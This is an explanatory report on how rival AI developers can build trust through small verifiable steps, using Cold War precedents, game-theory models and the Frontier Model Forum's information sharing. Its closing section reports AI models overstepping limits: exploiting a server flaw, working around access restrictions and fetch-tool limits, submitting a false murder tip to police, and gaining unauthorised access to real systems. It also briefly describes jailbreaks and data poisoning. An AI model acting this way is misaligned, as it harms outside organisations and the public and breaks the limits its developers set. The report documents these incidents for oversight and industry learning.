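# Small steps that build trust between AI developers, and how one developer chooses its next safety action

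## Why rival AI developers distrust each other, and what a confidence-building measure is

A confidence-building measure is a limited step that reduces suspicion between rivals by making their conduct or intentions easier to know. Diplomats developed the idea during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other might attack by surprise or start a war by mistake. In recent years, researchers and AI companies have tried to apply it to artificial intelligence, where the rivals are mostly private firms. The most important of these firms are frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

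### The companies and the pressure on them

In late 2026 the leading American AI developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company that now also builds AI models. They compete with several Chinese companies. Executives of all five American firms and the head of the chip maker Nvidia met President Trump in September 2026 around the launch of a voluntary safety pact, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

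The order among them is unsettled. In late November, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) rated Anthropic and OpenAI level on model quality in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*. He put annualized revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and roughly $70 billion for OpenAI, and their valuations at about $1.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion respectively. Eight days later, Pejic (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that OpenAI was in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last one.

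The companies are so close that a month matters. If a developer holds a model back for another month of safety testing, it alone loses customers and makes its investors nervous, while everybody, including its competitors, benefits from a smaller chance of a serious accident or misuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the extra month sets a developer back 10 units and spares each of five developers, including itself, 4 units of expected harm. A developer that tests alone ends up 6 units worse off. If all five test, each loses 10 units but is spared 20, and so ends up 10 better off. All of them prefer the second outcome, but none has a reason to start. Real companies may be less selfish. Some may prefer to be careful as long as the others are (game theorists call this an assurance game), but even they need grounds for believing that the others will be careful.

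People inside the companies describe the pressure similarly. In July 2026, the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that each company, and each country, was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, staff of Google and Meta. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a commercially driven "race to the bottom". These statements all come from interested parties, and they are poor evidence of how much safety work the pressure displaces, though they are good evidence that it exists.

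Competition can also push developers toward responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had tipped their decision. After a few such messages, Amodei wrote, the other companies became much more interested in that practice. Amodei calls such effects very strong but also concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real", and the evidence is one executive's experience of hiring.

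### What a rival cannot see

Competition breeds more suspicion because AI companies mostly cannot observe each other's work. A company may have its strongest models before anyone outside can try them, and Parekh reports that insiders at both Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their own unreleased models can do. Internal safeguards, which are measures that make a model less likely to cause harm or to be stolen or misused, are just as hard to observe. A competitor can check whether a public chatbot refuses to help with a bomb, but not who inside the company can copy the model or whether anyone is monitoring the agents that run there overnight.

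Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its limits and what testers found when they attacked it. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) noted that outsiders have trouble verifying these documents. The cards often describe the base model, before the final rounds of safety training, but the public gets only the later version, so nobody outside can repeat the tests. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024), which has four of the same authors, warned that unless the parties can test for themselves, they can bluff by overstating or understating their capabilities.

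Intentions are the hardest of all to judge, as the response to Amodei's September essay illustrates. Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader who fears a catastrophe and a leader who wants to freeze the field while ahead could have written the same essay. Even supposing that the concern was genuine, Karpf objected to leaving Amodei with so much power. Karpf notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal. Such a response is easy to give, though, so rivals learn very little from it.

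Amodei's own plan partly addresses this. Its first step is to give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei calls this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for the others. Later that month six companies signed the White House pact. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

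### Hotlines, manoeuvres and inspections

Governments have faced a similar problem before. The United Nations' standard definition describes confidence-building measures as planned procedures that countries use to prevent hostilities, avoid escalation, lower military tension and build mutual trust. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute, starts from this definition. Three agreements over 23 years show how the practice grew.

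The earliest of these measures was a telegraph line between Washington and Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown how badly the American and Soviet governments needed a quick way to talk, and in June 1963 their representatives signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva to create the hotline. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each government supplied the other with teleprinters. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the line to keep Moscow from misreading the movements of American warships in the Mediterranean. The hotline let one leader explain an alarming event in time for the other to consider the explanation, though it could not guarantee that the explanation was true.

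In 1975 the United States, Canada and 33 European states signed the Helsinki Final Act. They made a non-binding promise to announce any military manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Inviting foreign observers was optional, and on Soviet territory the promise covered only the area within 250 kilometres of the European borders. Because states would announce the date, place and size of big exercises, a large unannounced gathering of troops would stand out as a warning. A British minister told Parliament that NATO members had announced seven exercises by January 1976, including every one above the threshold (Hansard, 1976). East-West relations then worsened over Afghanistan, Poland and new missiles in Europe. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, wrote a history of the measures for the OSCE, the European security organisation that grew out of Helsinki. He counts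 72 large manoeuvres that states announced between 1975 and 1986, and observers attended 47 of them under tight restrictions.

The Stockholm agreement of 1986 was much tougher. According to the summary in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986), states had to give 42 days' notice of exercises that reached 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers to those above 17,000 troops. They could not hold exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless they had forecast them a year ahead. The largest change was inspection with no right of refusal, which let states check whether others had announced their exercises honestly. A state that doubted a neighbour's compliance could demand an inspection, and the neighbour had to answer within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. The inspectors could then spend up to 48 hours on the ground or in the air, though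 no state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

In this history, political will came before the strong measures, and the measures then added something to it, so it was not simply a case of each small step producing the trust for the next. Negotiators at the Stockholm talks argued for eighteen months over whether to adopt general declarations or concrete measures. A substantial agreement came within reach only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept inspection. Richter's OSCE article credits the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, with making this possible, and concludes that states could strengthen the early measures only once a general relaxation of tension had begun. The first mutual observations, in 1987, helped build trust by confirming compliance and bringing officers from the two sides into professional contact. More hopefully, Shoker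 and colleagues note that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine, under a data exchange that dates from the Cold War.

### The 2023 workshop

In 2023, OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on which of these measures might suit AI. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The proceedings have 23 named authors, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face (which hosts openly available models) and researchers from several policy institutes. No named author came from Google or Meta, though some participants chose to stay anonymous.

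Shoker and colleagues list seven measures and are frank about the weak points of each.

| Measure | What the parties do | A weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Keep a direct line open for emergencies | The other side may not pick up: in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary |
| Incident sharing | Report failures and near misses to each other or to a third party | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident, or why a party would report its own |
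| Model, transparency and system cards | Publish a system's uses, limits and test results | Outsiders struggle to verify the contents |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Mark AI-made material so that others can trace its source | Attackers can strip the marks; ordinary image compression removes some |
| Collaborative red teaming | Attack a model together to find out what it can do | Export rules on weapons-related information limit what testers may try |
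| Table-top exercises | Act out a crisis and compare responses | Organising one is hard where trust is low |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Pool safety tests and examples of requests that a model should refuse | Refusals cover only the dangers that people already know about |

Cold War confidence-building measures could not be applied to AI unchanged. Governments commanded the troops whose movements they promised to announce, whereas private companies build most of the advanced AI models, so a deal between ministries would leave out the people who hold the relevant facts. Inspectors can count tanks, but they would learn little about an owner's plans from finding an AI model, since the same model can summarise intelligence reports or help write a school essay. Companies also have to protect trade secrets and their users' privacy. For incident reports, Shoker and colleagues suggest borrowing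 methods from industries that already share such reports, including anonymised data, trusted third parties and confidentiality agreements. Some kinds of coordination between competitors are also, as Amodei puts it, "legally challenging".

AI developers can share information more easily than armies could, because research that makes a model safer is partly separate from research that makes it more capable. A company can share a set of dangerous questions that a model should refuse to answer while keeping secret how it built the model. Shoker and colleagues say this is why commercial developers often publish their safety tests. The separation is imperfect, since a competitor can learn from test results what the model can do.

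The list is also limited as a guide to company behaviour because the workshop was about conflict between states. Its participants were thinking more about deepfakes in a military crisis than about competing companies rushing to release models. They could not say which incentives would persuade countries to take part. An offer of shared data would mean little to the United States or China, which already have plenty. They also left open who would staff and run an incident database. Some of the ideas have progressed since then. The organisers later urged AI firms to develop their testing methods together through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed.

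### One developer's next step

Confidence-building measures concern what rivals know about each other, but a developer usually has to make everyday decisions without that knowledge. Suppose a company has finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The company's safety framework, a published policy that sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities, requires a model with this skill to have a filter that blocks requests for attack code. After engineers build the filter, a manager proposes holding the release for two more weeks so that outside testers can try to get around it.

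Those two weeks are a marginal safety action, meaning one additional safety step judged by how much it changes total risk given what everyone else is doing. If the company has a two-month lead over its nearest rival, it can use that time for caution, and the manager is proposing to use a quarter of it.

Whether that is a good use of the time depends heavily on facts outside the company. If a rival already sells an equally skilled model with no filter, attackers will use that one, and two weeks of testing may prevent very little. If the rival is undecided about the same choice and would follow a competitor's example, the benefit of the delay could be far larger than its effect on one product. The manager probably does not know which is true. This raises two questions: which small steps change what rivals believe or do, and how should a single developer choose among the steps open to it?

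## How small steps can build trust

A small step can make a rival more trusting, but this matters only if the rival's best choice depends on what it expects others to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of a clash between private and common interest, the best choice is the same whatever the others do. The five developers weighing an extra month of testing faced such a dilemma, so each would skip the tests even if it were certain that its rivals were careful.

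### When trust decides the outcome

Now take two developers in an assurance game, each willing to be careful if the other is. Their payoffs are invented, and a higher number is better:

| A developer's payoff | If the rival is careful | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Being careful | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a developer believes that its rival will be careful with probability p. Being careful then brings the developer 4p on average, and racing brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is at least as good as racing when 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p is at least 2/3. Two developers who would both like to be careful will still race if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to be careful, and each will end up with 2 instead of 4.

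If racing against a careful rival gave a developer 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would give an expected 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from being careful at any probability p, so no amount of reassurance about the rival would help.

Which game AI developers are playing depends largely on how dangerous racing is for them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. At low risk, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, as in the assurance game, racing and pacing are both stable, where pacing means that both firms keep level with safety research. At high risk, all-out racing is no longer stable, because a leader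 gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the middle range, where trust matters, runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. The range is (1 − g)β wide, so trust matters at more levels of risk when each firm's progress lowers its rival's profit more.

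A developer that thinks the danger is small may face no dilemma. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose unsafe development each expect 68 points if there is no accident, compared with 59 for two who always choose safe development. An accident wipes out a player's whole score, so both players do better by being cautious only if constant unsafe play carries an accident risk above about 13%. A player who puts the risk at 5% would prefer that both race, however much it trusts the other. The figures in both models are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

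### What an act reveals

Now suppose the game is an assurance game, and a developer thinks its rival equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. At 0.5 its trust falls short of the required 2/3, so it races. Then the rival does something that 90% of trustworthy companies would do and only 30% of untrustworthy ones. Out of 100 such rivals, 50 are trustworthy and 45 of those would act, while 15 of the 50 untrustworthy ones would act too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the share of trustworthy companies among those that act:

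(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a rival is trustworthy, and can be careful instead of racing once that figure reaches 2/3. The rival then takes a safety step that 90% of trustworthy companies would take, but only 30% of untrustworthy ones. The developer's trust rises to 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75, so it can be careful. If 80% of untrustworthy companies would have taken the step, trust rises only to 0.45 / 0.85, or about 0.53, and the developer goes on racing. It would take six steps of this weaker kind to reach 2/3, provided that a company that faked one was no more likely to fake the next. If the rival declines a step that only 30% of untrustworthy companies would take, trust drops from 0.5 to 0.125.

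The calculation assumes that a trustworthy rival will be careful. But such a rival may still race if it distrusts the developer watching it, so each developer has to reassure the other.

A costly signal is an act that reveals intentions because an untrustworthy actor would lose too much by imitating it. The loss has to fall mainly on untrustworthy actors. Endorsing a slowdown fails this test, but Anthropic's promise of standing access for outside evaluators may pass it. A company that intends to break its safety commitments should have more to lose from such access, since the evaluators may catch it.

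The political scientist Andrew Kydd turned this idea into a theory of how rivals reassure each other. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that reassurance can work if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They usually should be, because cooperating exposes both kinds to exploitation, but only the untrustworthy kind also gives up the gain from exploiting its partner. Kydd used this theory in a later book to explain the end of the Cold War. He argued that Gorbachev's unilateral steps to disengage from Europe won over suspicious observers because an expansionist leader would not have taken them.

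The size of the first step is critical. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out and tests a two-round version of Kydd's model. A trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner. For a hostile player, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type loses 1 by cooperating with a defector and gets 0 from mutual defection. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a factor s.

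Let t be the chance that the partner is trustworthy, and s the first round's stakes as a multiple of the second's. A hostile player who defects at once reveals its hostility and expects a payoff of 2st. If it cooperates first and defects in the second round, it expects t(s + 2) − (1 − t)s. Pretending to be trustworthy is no better than defecting at once when s is at least 2t. A trustworthy player will risk cooperating as long as s(1 − 2t) is no more than 2t. If t is one third, the first round's stakes must therefore be between two thirds and twice those of the second. If t is one tenth, the range narrows to between 20% and 25%. The range never disappears, which is why Kydd held that trustworthy states can always find a suitable signal, however suspicious they are at the start.

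Real players do worse than that. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for money, and told them the odds that their partner was trustworthy. As predicted, trustworthy players sent a larger share of the cooperative signals when the first round was worth more: nearly 85% when it was worth double the second round, but less than 60% when it was worth a fifth. Yet pairs of trustworthy players cooperated only 54% of the time under the best conditions. When initial trust was low, they failed in 60% to 80% of cases, even at middling stakes, where the theory predicts the best results. Many were too pessimistic. In one high-trust setting, cooperating at the start earned 91 cents on average, while defecting earned 65. Company executives may or may not calculate better than students, but a developer that sends a good signal should still expect some well-meaning rivals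 to disregard it.

### Osgood's ladder of concessions

In 1962, long before these models, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical procedure for hostile powers, which he called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction). Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints the ground rules, which amount to the following sequence.

1. One side chooses a conciliatory step that the other side could not have predicted.
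2. It announces the step in public before carrying it out, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to respond in some form.
3. It carries out the step, and means it, since rivals and allies will both soon notice a sham.
4. It takes further steps in different fields, such as science, trade and law as well as weapons.
5. It takes bigger risks as the other side reciprocates, and keeps the initiatives going for a considerable time even if no reply comes or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.

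The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* adds that each step should be small and reversible enough to leave security intact, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. These aims conflict, because even an untrustworthy government can risk a step that it can easily reverse. The early steps will therefore persuade few sceptics by themselves.

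The usual evidence for GRIT comes from 1963. In a June speech, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The Soviet Union then matched the American pause in atmospheric tests while the two governments negotiated a treaty. They also reached the hotline agreement during those weeks.

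By autumn the exchange had begun to stall, and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that it had succeeded too well. Moscow began to offer initiatives of its own, which pressured Washington to match moves it had not chosen. West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching. The episode is encouraging but a poor test of Osgood's scheme. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech and that he himself had not heard of GRIT until decades later. The missile crisis had also frightened both governments only months before. Neither side gave up anything that closed off its future options. The treaty, for example, left underground testing legal.

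An AI developer could follow the same sequence in modest steps. It might announce that it will publish the full safety tests for its next model, invite competitors to do the same, publish on schedule, and then give outsiders deeper access only to the extent that competitors reciprocate.

### Reciprocity and small beginnings

Osgood asked the first mover to keep going for some time even if the other side did not respond. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, studied a stricter rule. Around 1980 he invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move.

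Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Trust then matters because a developer that races today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. Take the version above in which racing against a careful rival has a payoff of 5, and suppose that after each round there is an even chance of another. Two developers who both play Tit for Tat each expect 8 in total, and two who always race each expect 4. If one plays Tit for Tat against a constant racer, it expects 2 and the racer expects 7. Reciprocating is now the best response to a reciprocator. A developer with trust p expects 8p + 2(1 − p) from reciprocating and 7p + 4(1 − p) from racing, so reciprocating is at least as good once p reaches 2/3, the same threshold as in the original assurance game.

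In economist Joel Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), two partners who are unsure of each other jointly set the stakes of their relationship and decide at each point whether to cooperate or betray. His *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) finds that in the most efficient arrangements the partners generally start small and let the stakes grow, and that partners of good faith can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. Small stakes limit the damage from an early betrayal. They also expose bad partners, because a party with nothing to gain from long-term cooperation may cheat early, when little is at risk, according to a research-grant summary on Grantome. Companies buying from an unfamiliar foreign supplier can use a trial order in much the same way, according to Rauch and Watson's *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (1999).

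Starting too small is also a mistake. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had anonymous partners play a prisoner's dilemma twice and varied the share of the total stakes in each round. Partners earned most when the first round had somewhat more than a third of the total. Players who could propose the split gradually moved towards that proportion, and they earned more than players who were given the same split by a computer. Proposing a sensible first step may itself reassure a partner, though Andreoni and colleagues leave the explanation open.

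### Five factors for AI developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then at OpenAI, applied this kind of reasoning to their own industry in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They compared the expected value of cooperating with that of defecting, as in the 2/3 calculation, and identified five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the four payoffs. The table applies all five factors to the worked game and pairs each with a step that Askell and colleagues suggest or discuss.

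| Factor | Change in the worked game | A practical step |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The belief that the rival will be careful rises, say from 0.5 to 0.75 | Explain release decisions, admit outside visitors to the laboratory and pay outsiders to find flaws |
| Shared upside | Mutual care pays 5 instead of 4 | Give developers that keep to agreed norms early access to new computing hardware |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone pays 1 instead of 0 | Pool safety research, so that care costs less even if a rival defects |
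| Low advantage | Racing against a careful rival pays 2 instead of 3 | Impose fines or legal liability for neglecting safety |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing pays 1 instead of 2 | Publicise evidence of accidents and misuse, so that developers stop underrating the cost |

Any one of the four payoff changes lowers the required level of trust from 2/3 to 1/2, so a government that can't make rivals trust each other can still help by making betrayal less rewarding. Cross-evaluation, in which two developers run their safety tests on each other's models, mainly helps with the first factor, trust.

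Askell and colleagues did not test these arguments about incentives on companies. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they concede that latecomers often do better. They also treat care as a yes-or-no choice, but a company can cut its testing by a tenth without fully realizing that it has defected. The scheme is hard to apply to the present race because Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder between close front-runners, which is consistent with the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

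### Where small steps fail

Everything so far assumes that developers can see what their rivals do. Suppose that observers misread the telling signal one time in five, in either direction. They would then see it from 74% of trustworthy rivals and 38% of untrustworthy ones, and trust would rise from 0.5 to only 0.66, just short of the threshold. Errors also damage reciprocity. If one of two Tit for Tat players mistakes a careful move for a betrayal, it retaliates, and the two then take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2.5 a round instead of 4. Axelrod proposed adding some forgiveness, so that a single bad report does not start a cycle of retaliation. A forgiving developer will sometimes let a real betrayal pass, so it also needs to observe its rivals more accurately.

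Delayed information is a problem even if it is perfect. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose internal models stay hidden until release. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and a rival's progress becomes visible only after six months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. They find that in part of the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten it.

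Reciprocity also depends on the players expecting further rounds. In the repeated game above, if the chance of another round falls from 50% to 40%, the trust required rises from 67% to about 86%, and below one in three no amount of trust is enough. A developer that expects its next model to settle the race is close to that position. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-off game. Developers could respond by dividing the decisive stake, for instance by agreeing on checks at several points during a training run instead of one promise about the finished model. Kydd's model needs only two rounds, but it also shows the limit of this approach. If the second round matters ten times as much as the first, a hostile player gains by faking cooperation in the first whenever trust is above 5%, so the early step proves very little. Shared fear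 may still slow the race when trust can't be built this way. In Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case, a leader that believes the danger is that great slows down without trusting anybody.

Caution is harder to justify with several rivals. If one racer is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's caution, a developer with four competitors needs all four to be careful. If each has an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four will be is only 41%. Raising that to 2/3 requires about 90% confidence in each. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends the two-company race game to larger groups, reports that human players vary more in their strategies than leading AI models do, so a group of five may well include a racer. Laboratory work cited by Andreoni and colleagues suggests that groups coordinate better when they start small and add members slowly. Two or three developers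 could begin this way, as long as they choose steps they can sustain while others stay out. Many safety measures also do some good even if one company refuses them, so the all-or-nothing calculation is too pessimistic for those measures.

The most difficult rival is one that cooperates only while cooperating requires little sacrifice. It shares threat reports for years and signs every statement, then defects once it has a model that makes defecting worthwhile. Until then, its record looks the same as a trustworthy company's. Kydd and Watson propose raising the stakes in stages, so that a cheat must repeatedly choose between a moderate gain now and a larger one that it may never reach. The experiments support this up to a point, because even after the most expensive signal that Yoder and Haynes tested, about 15% of the apparent cooperators were hostile. A careful developer would therefore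 keep checking a rival that has passed every earlier test, and would avoid any step so large that a single betrayal could decide the race.

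## Sharing information about threats, flaws and incidents

An AI developer can warn a rival of a danger without slowing its own work much. If criminals find wording that makes one company's model write attack code, the same wording may work on a competitor's model, and a short message could let the competitor block it in time. The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, but SpaceX and the Chinese developers have not.

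### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* outlines. It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone corrupt a model or get round its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data.
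- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A company might share who is behind an attack, how they got in or what technical traces they left.
- Capabilities of concern are skills that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

The Forum has explained only roughly how information gets from one company to another. Before the signing, it spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to work out what the members could share and what legal protection they needed. It also tested the idea on published material. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports, the Forum helped notify researchers in similar jobs at the other companies.

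Under the agreement, members may share an item only if it fits one of the three categories. It goes confidentially through the Forum's legal and technical systems to the teams that build defences at other members. These teams may use it only for the nine purposes related to safety or security listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a team may turn a rival's jailbreak into test questions, or use it to generate training examples that close a gap in its own model's safeguards.

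The Forum's public accounts omit the agreement's text and many of its terms. Sharing is voluntary, so presumably no member has to send anything. But an outsider cannot tell whether members have a deadline for passing on a serious flaw, whether a sender can stay anonymous or choose the recipients, or what penalty, if any, a member faces for using a report to improve a product. The penalty probably matters most for trust, because a company that expects its rivals to misuse its reports unpunished will withhold the valuable ones.

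### The first year's results

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum used this material to write guidance on how models should answer dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity, which could help either a researcher or an attacker. It also built datasets for testing the answers. It next plans a pilot with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, but has not named any candidates.

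The Frontier Model Forum has also produced a method for rating the severity of jailbreaks that bypass a model's cyber safeguards. Amazon, which helped develop it, said the industry previously had no agreed method. A common scale makes warnings more useful because it helps a security team that receives many jailbreak reports decide which to fix first.

The Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but its updates contain no figures. Outsiders can't tell how many items the members exchanged, whether all six contributed, or how quickly they fixed problems. The Forum also depends on the industry's support, so it has an interest in looking successful.

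Details of unfixed flaws have to stay secret, but totals would give attackers little help. However, a company can raise its total by sending trivial reports. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, touched on this in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, urging Congress to favour channels that carry meaningful, usable information over sheer volume.

Measuring what the warnings achieve would be more informative. The Forum could sample shared jailbreaks and record how often each one worked on every member's model before the warning and a month after it. It could then compare the drop with the drop for jailbreaks that nobody had shared. Without that comparison, the Forum would take credit for fixes that companies would have made by themselves.

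### Cooperation against copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had also begun sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that were copying their models through distillation.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. The second model gains much of the first one's ability at far lower cost. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but the American companies object when competitors do it in violation of their terms of service. Each company sees only the questions sent to its own models, so sharing this information could expose a competitor that spreads its questions across several companies.

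There is a real safety argument for stopping distillation. Meserole told Congress that it transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that if the copier releases the new model openly, criminals can use it without restriction. Meserole also argued that no effort to secure American infrastructure would work unless the country dealt with distillation too.

However, the companies would have had just as much reason to cooperate if they cared only about revenue, because a cheap copy can take customers from all of them. Joining the effort therefore reveals little about a company's attitude to safety. Suppose 95% of trustworthy companies and 90% of untrustworthy ones would join. Seeing a rival join would raise a developer's trust in it only from 0.5 to 0.51.

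A warning that helps only its recipient would be better evidence that the sender isn't purely selfish. If OpenAI found a flaw that affected only Google's model, and OpenAI were purely selfish, it would keep quiet and let Google take the blame when someone exploited the flaw. The Forum's categories cover such flaws, but the Forum has not revealed whether anyone has sent such a warning.

The cooperation may still make later steps easier. Security staff at the three companies can learn whom to call and whether a rival keeps shared information confidential while the stakes are moderate. The same companies are planning a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. But the cooperation may make later steps harder with Chinese developers, who would have little reason to trust an exchange that American companies had used against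 them. Any global effort to reduce risk needs those developers too.

### When a developer's own model causes the incident

Companies have more to lose from sharing their own failures than from sharing news of a common opponent. On 9 October 2026, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company disclosed four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude:

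- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

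ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes a case about which the Philadelphia Police Department issued its own statement. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on the department's website for unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

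Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and said that a public report would follow that Friday, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Because nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, better monitoring could have shortened it by more than two months, but a strict reporting deadline could have shortened it by nine days at most.

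More serious incidents took even longer to find. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly, so it used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed some transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, staff found the missing set, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Preparing to share its records with an outsider evidently made the company's own search more thorough.

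The Forum's May brief separates three activities that people often confuse. The false tip shows how they differ:

| Activity | How it works | What it could mean for the false tip |
|---|---|---|
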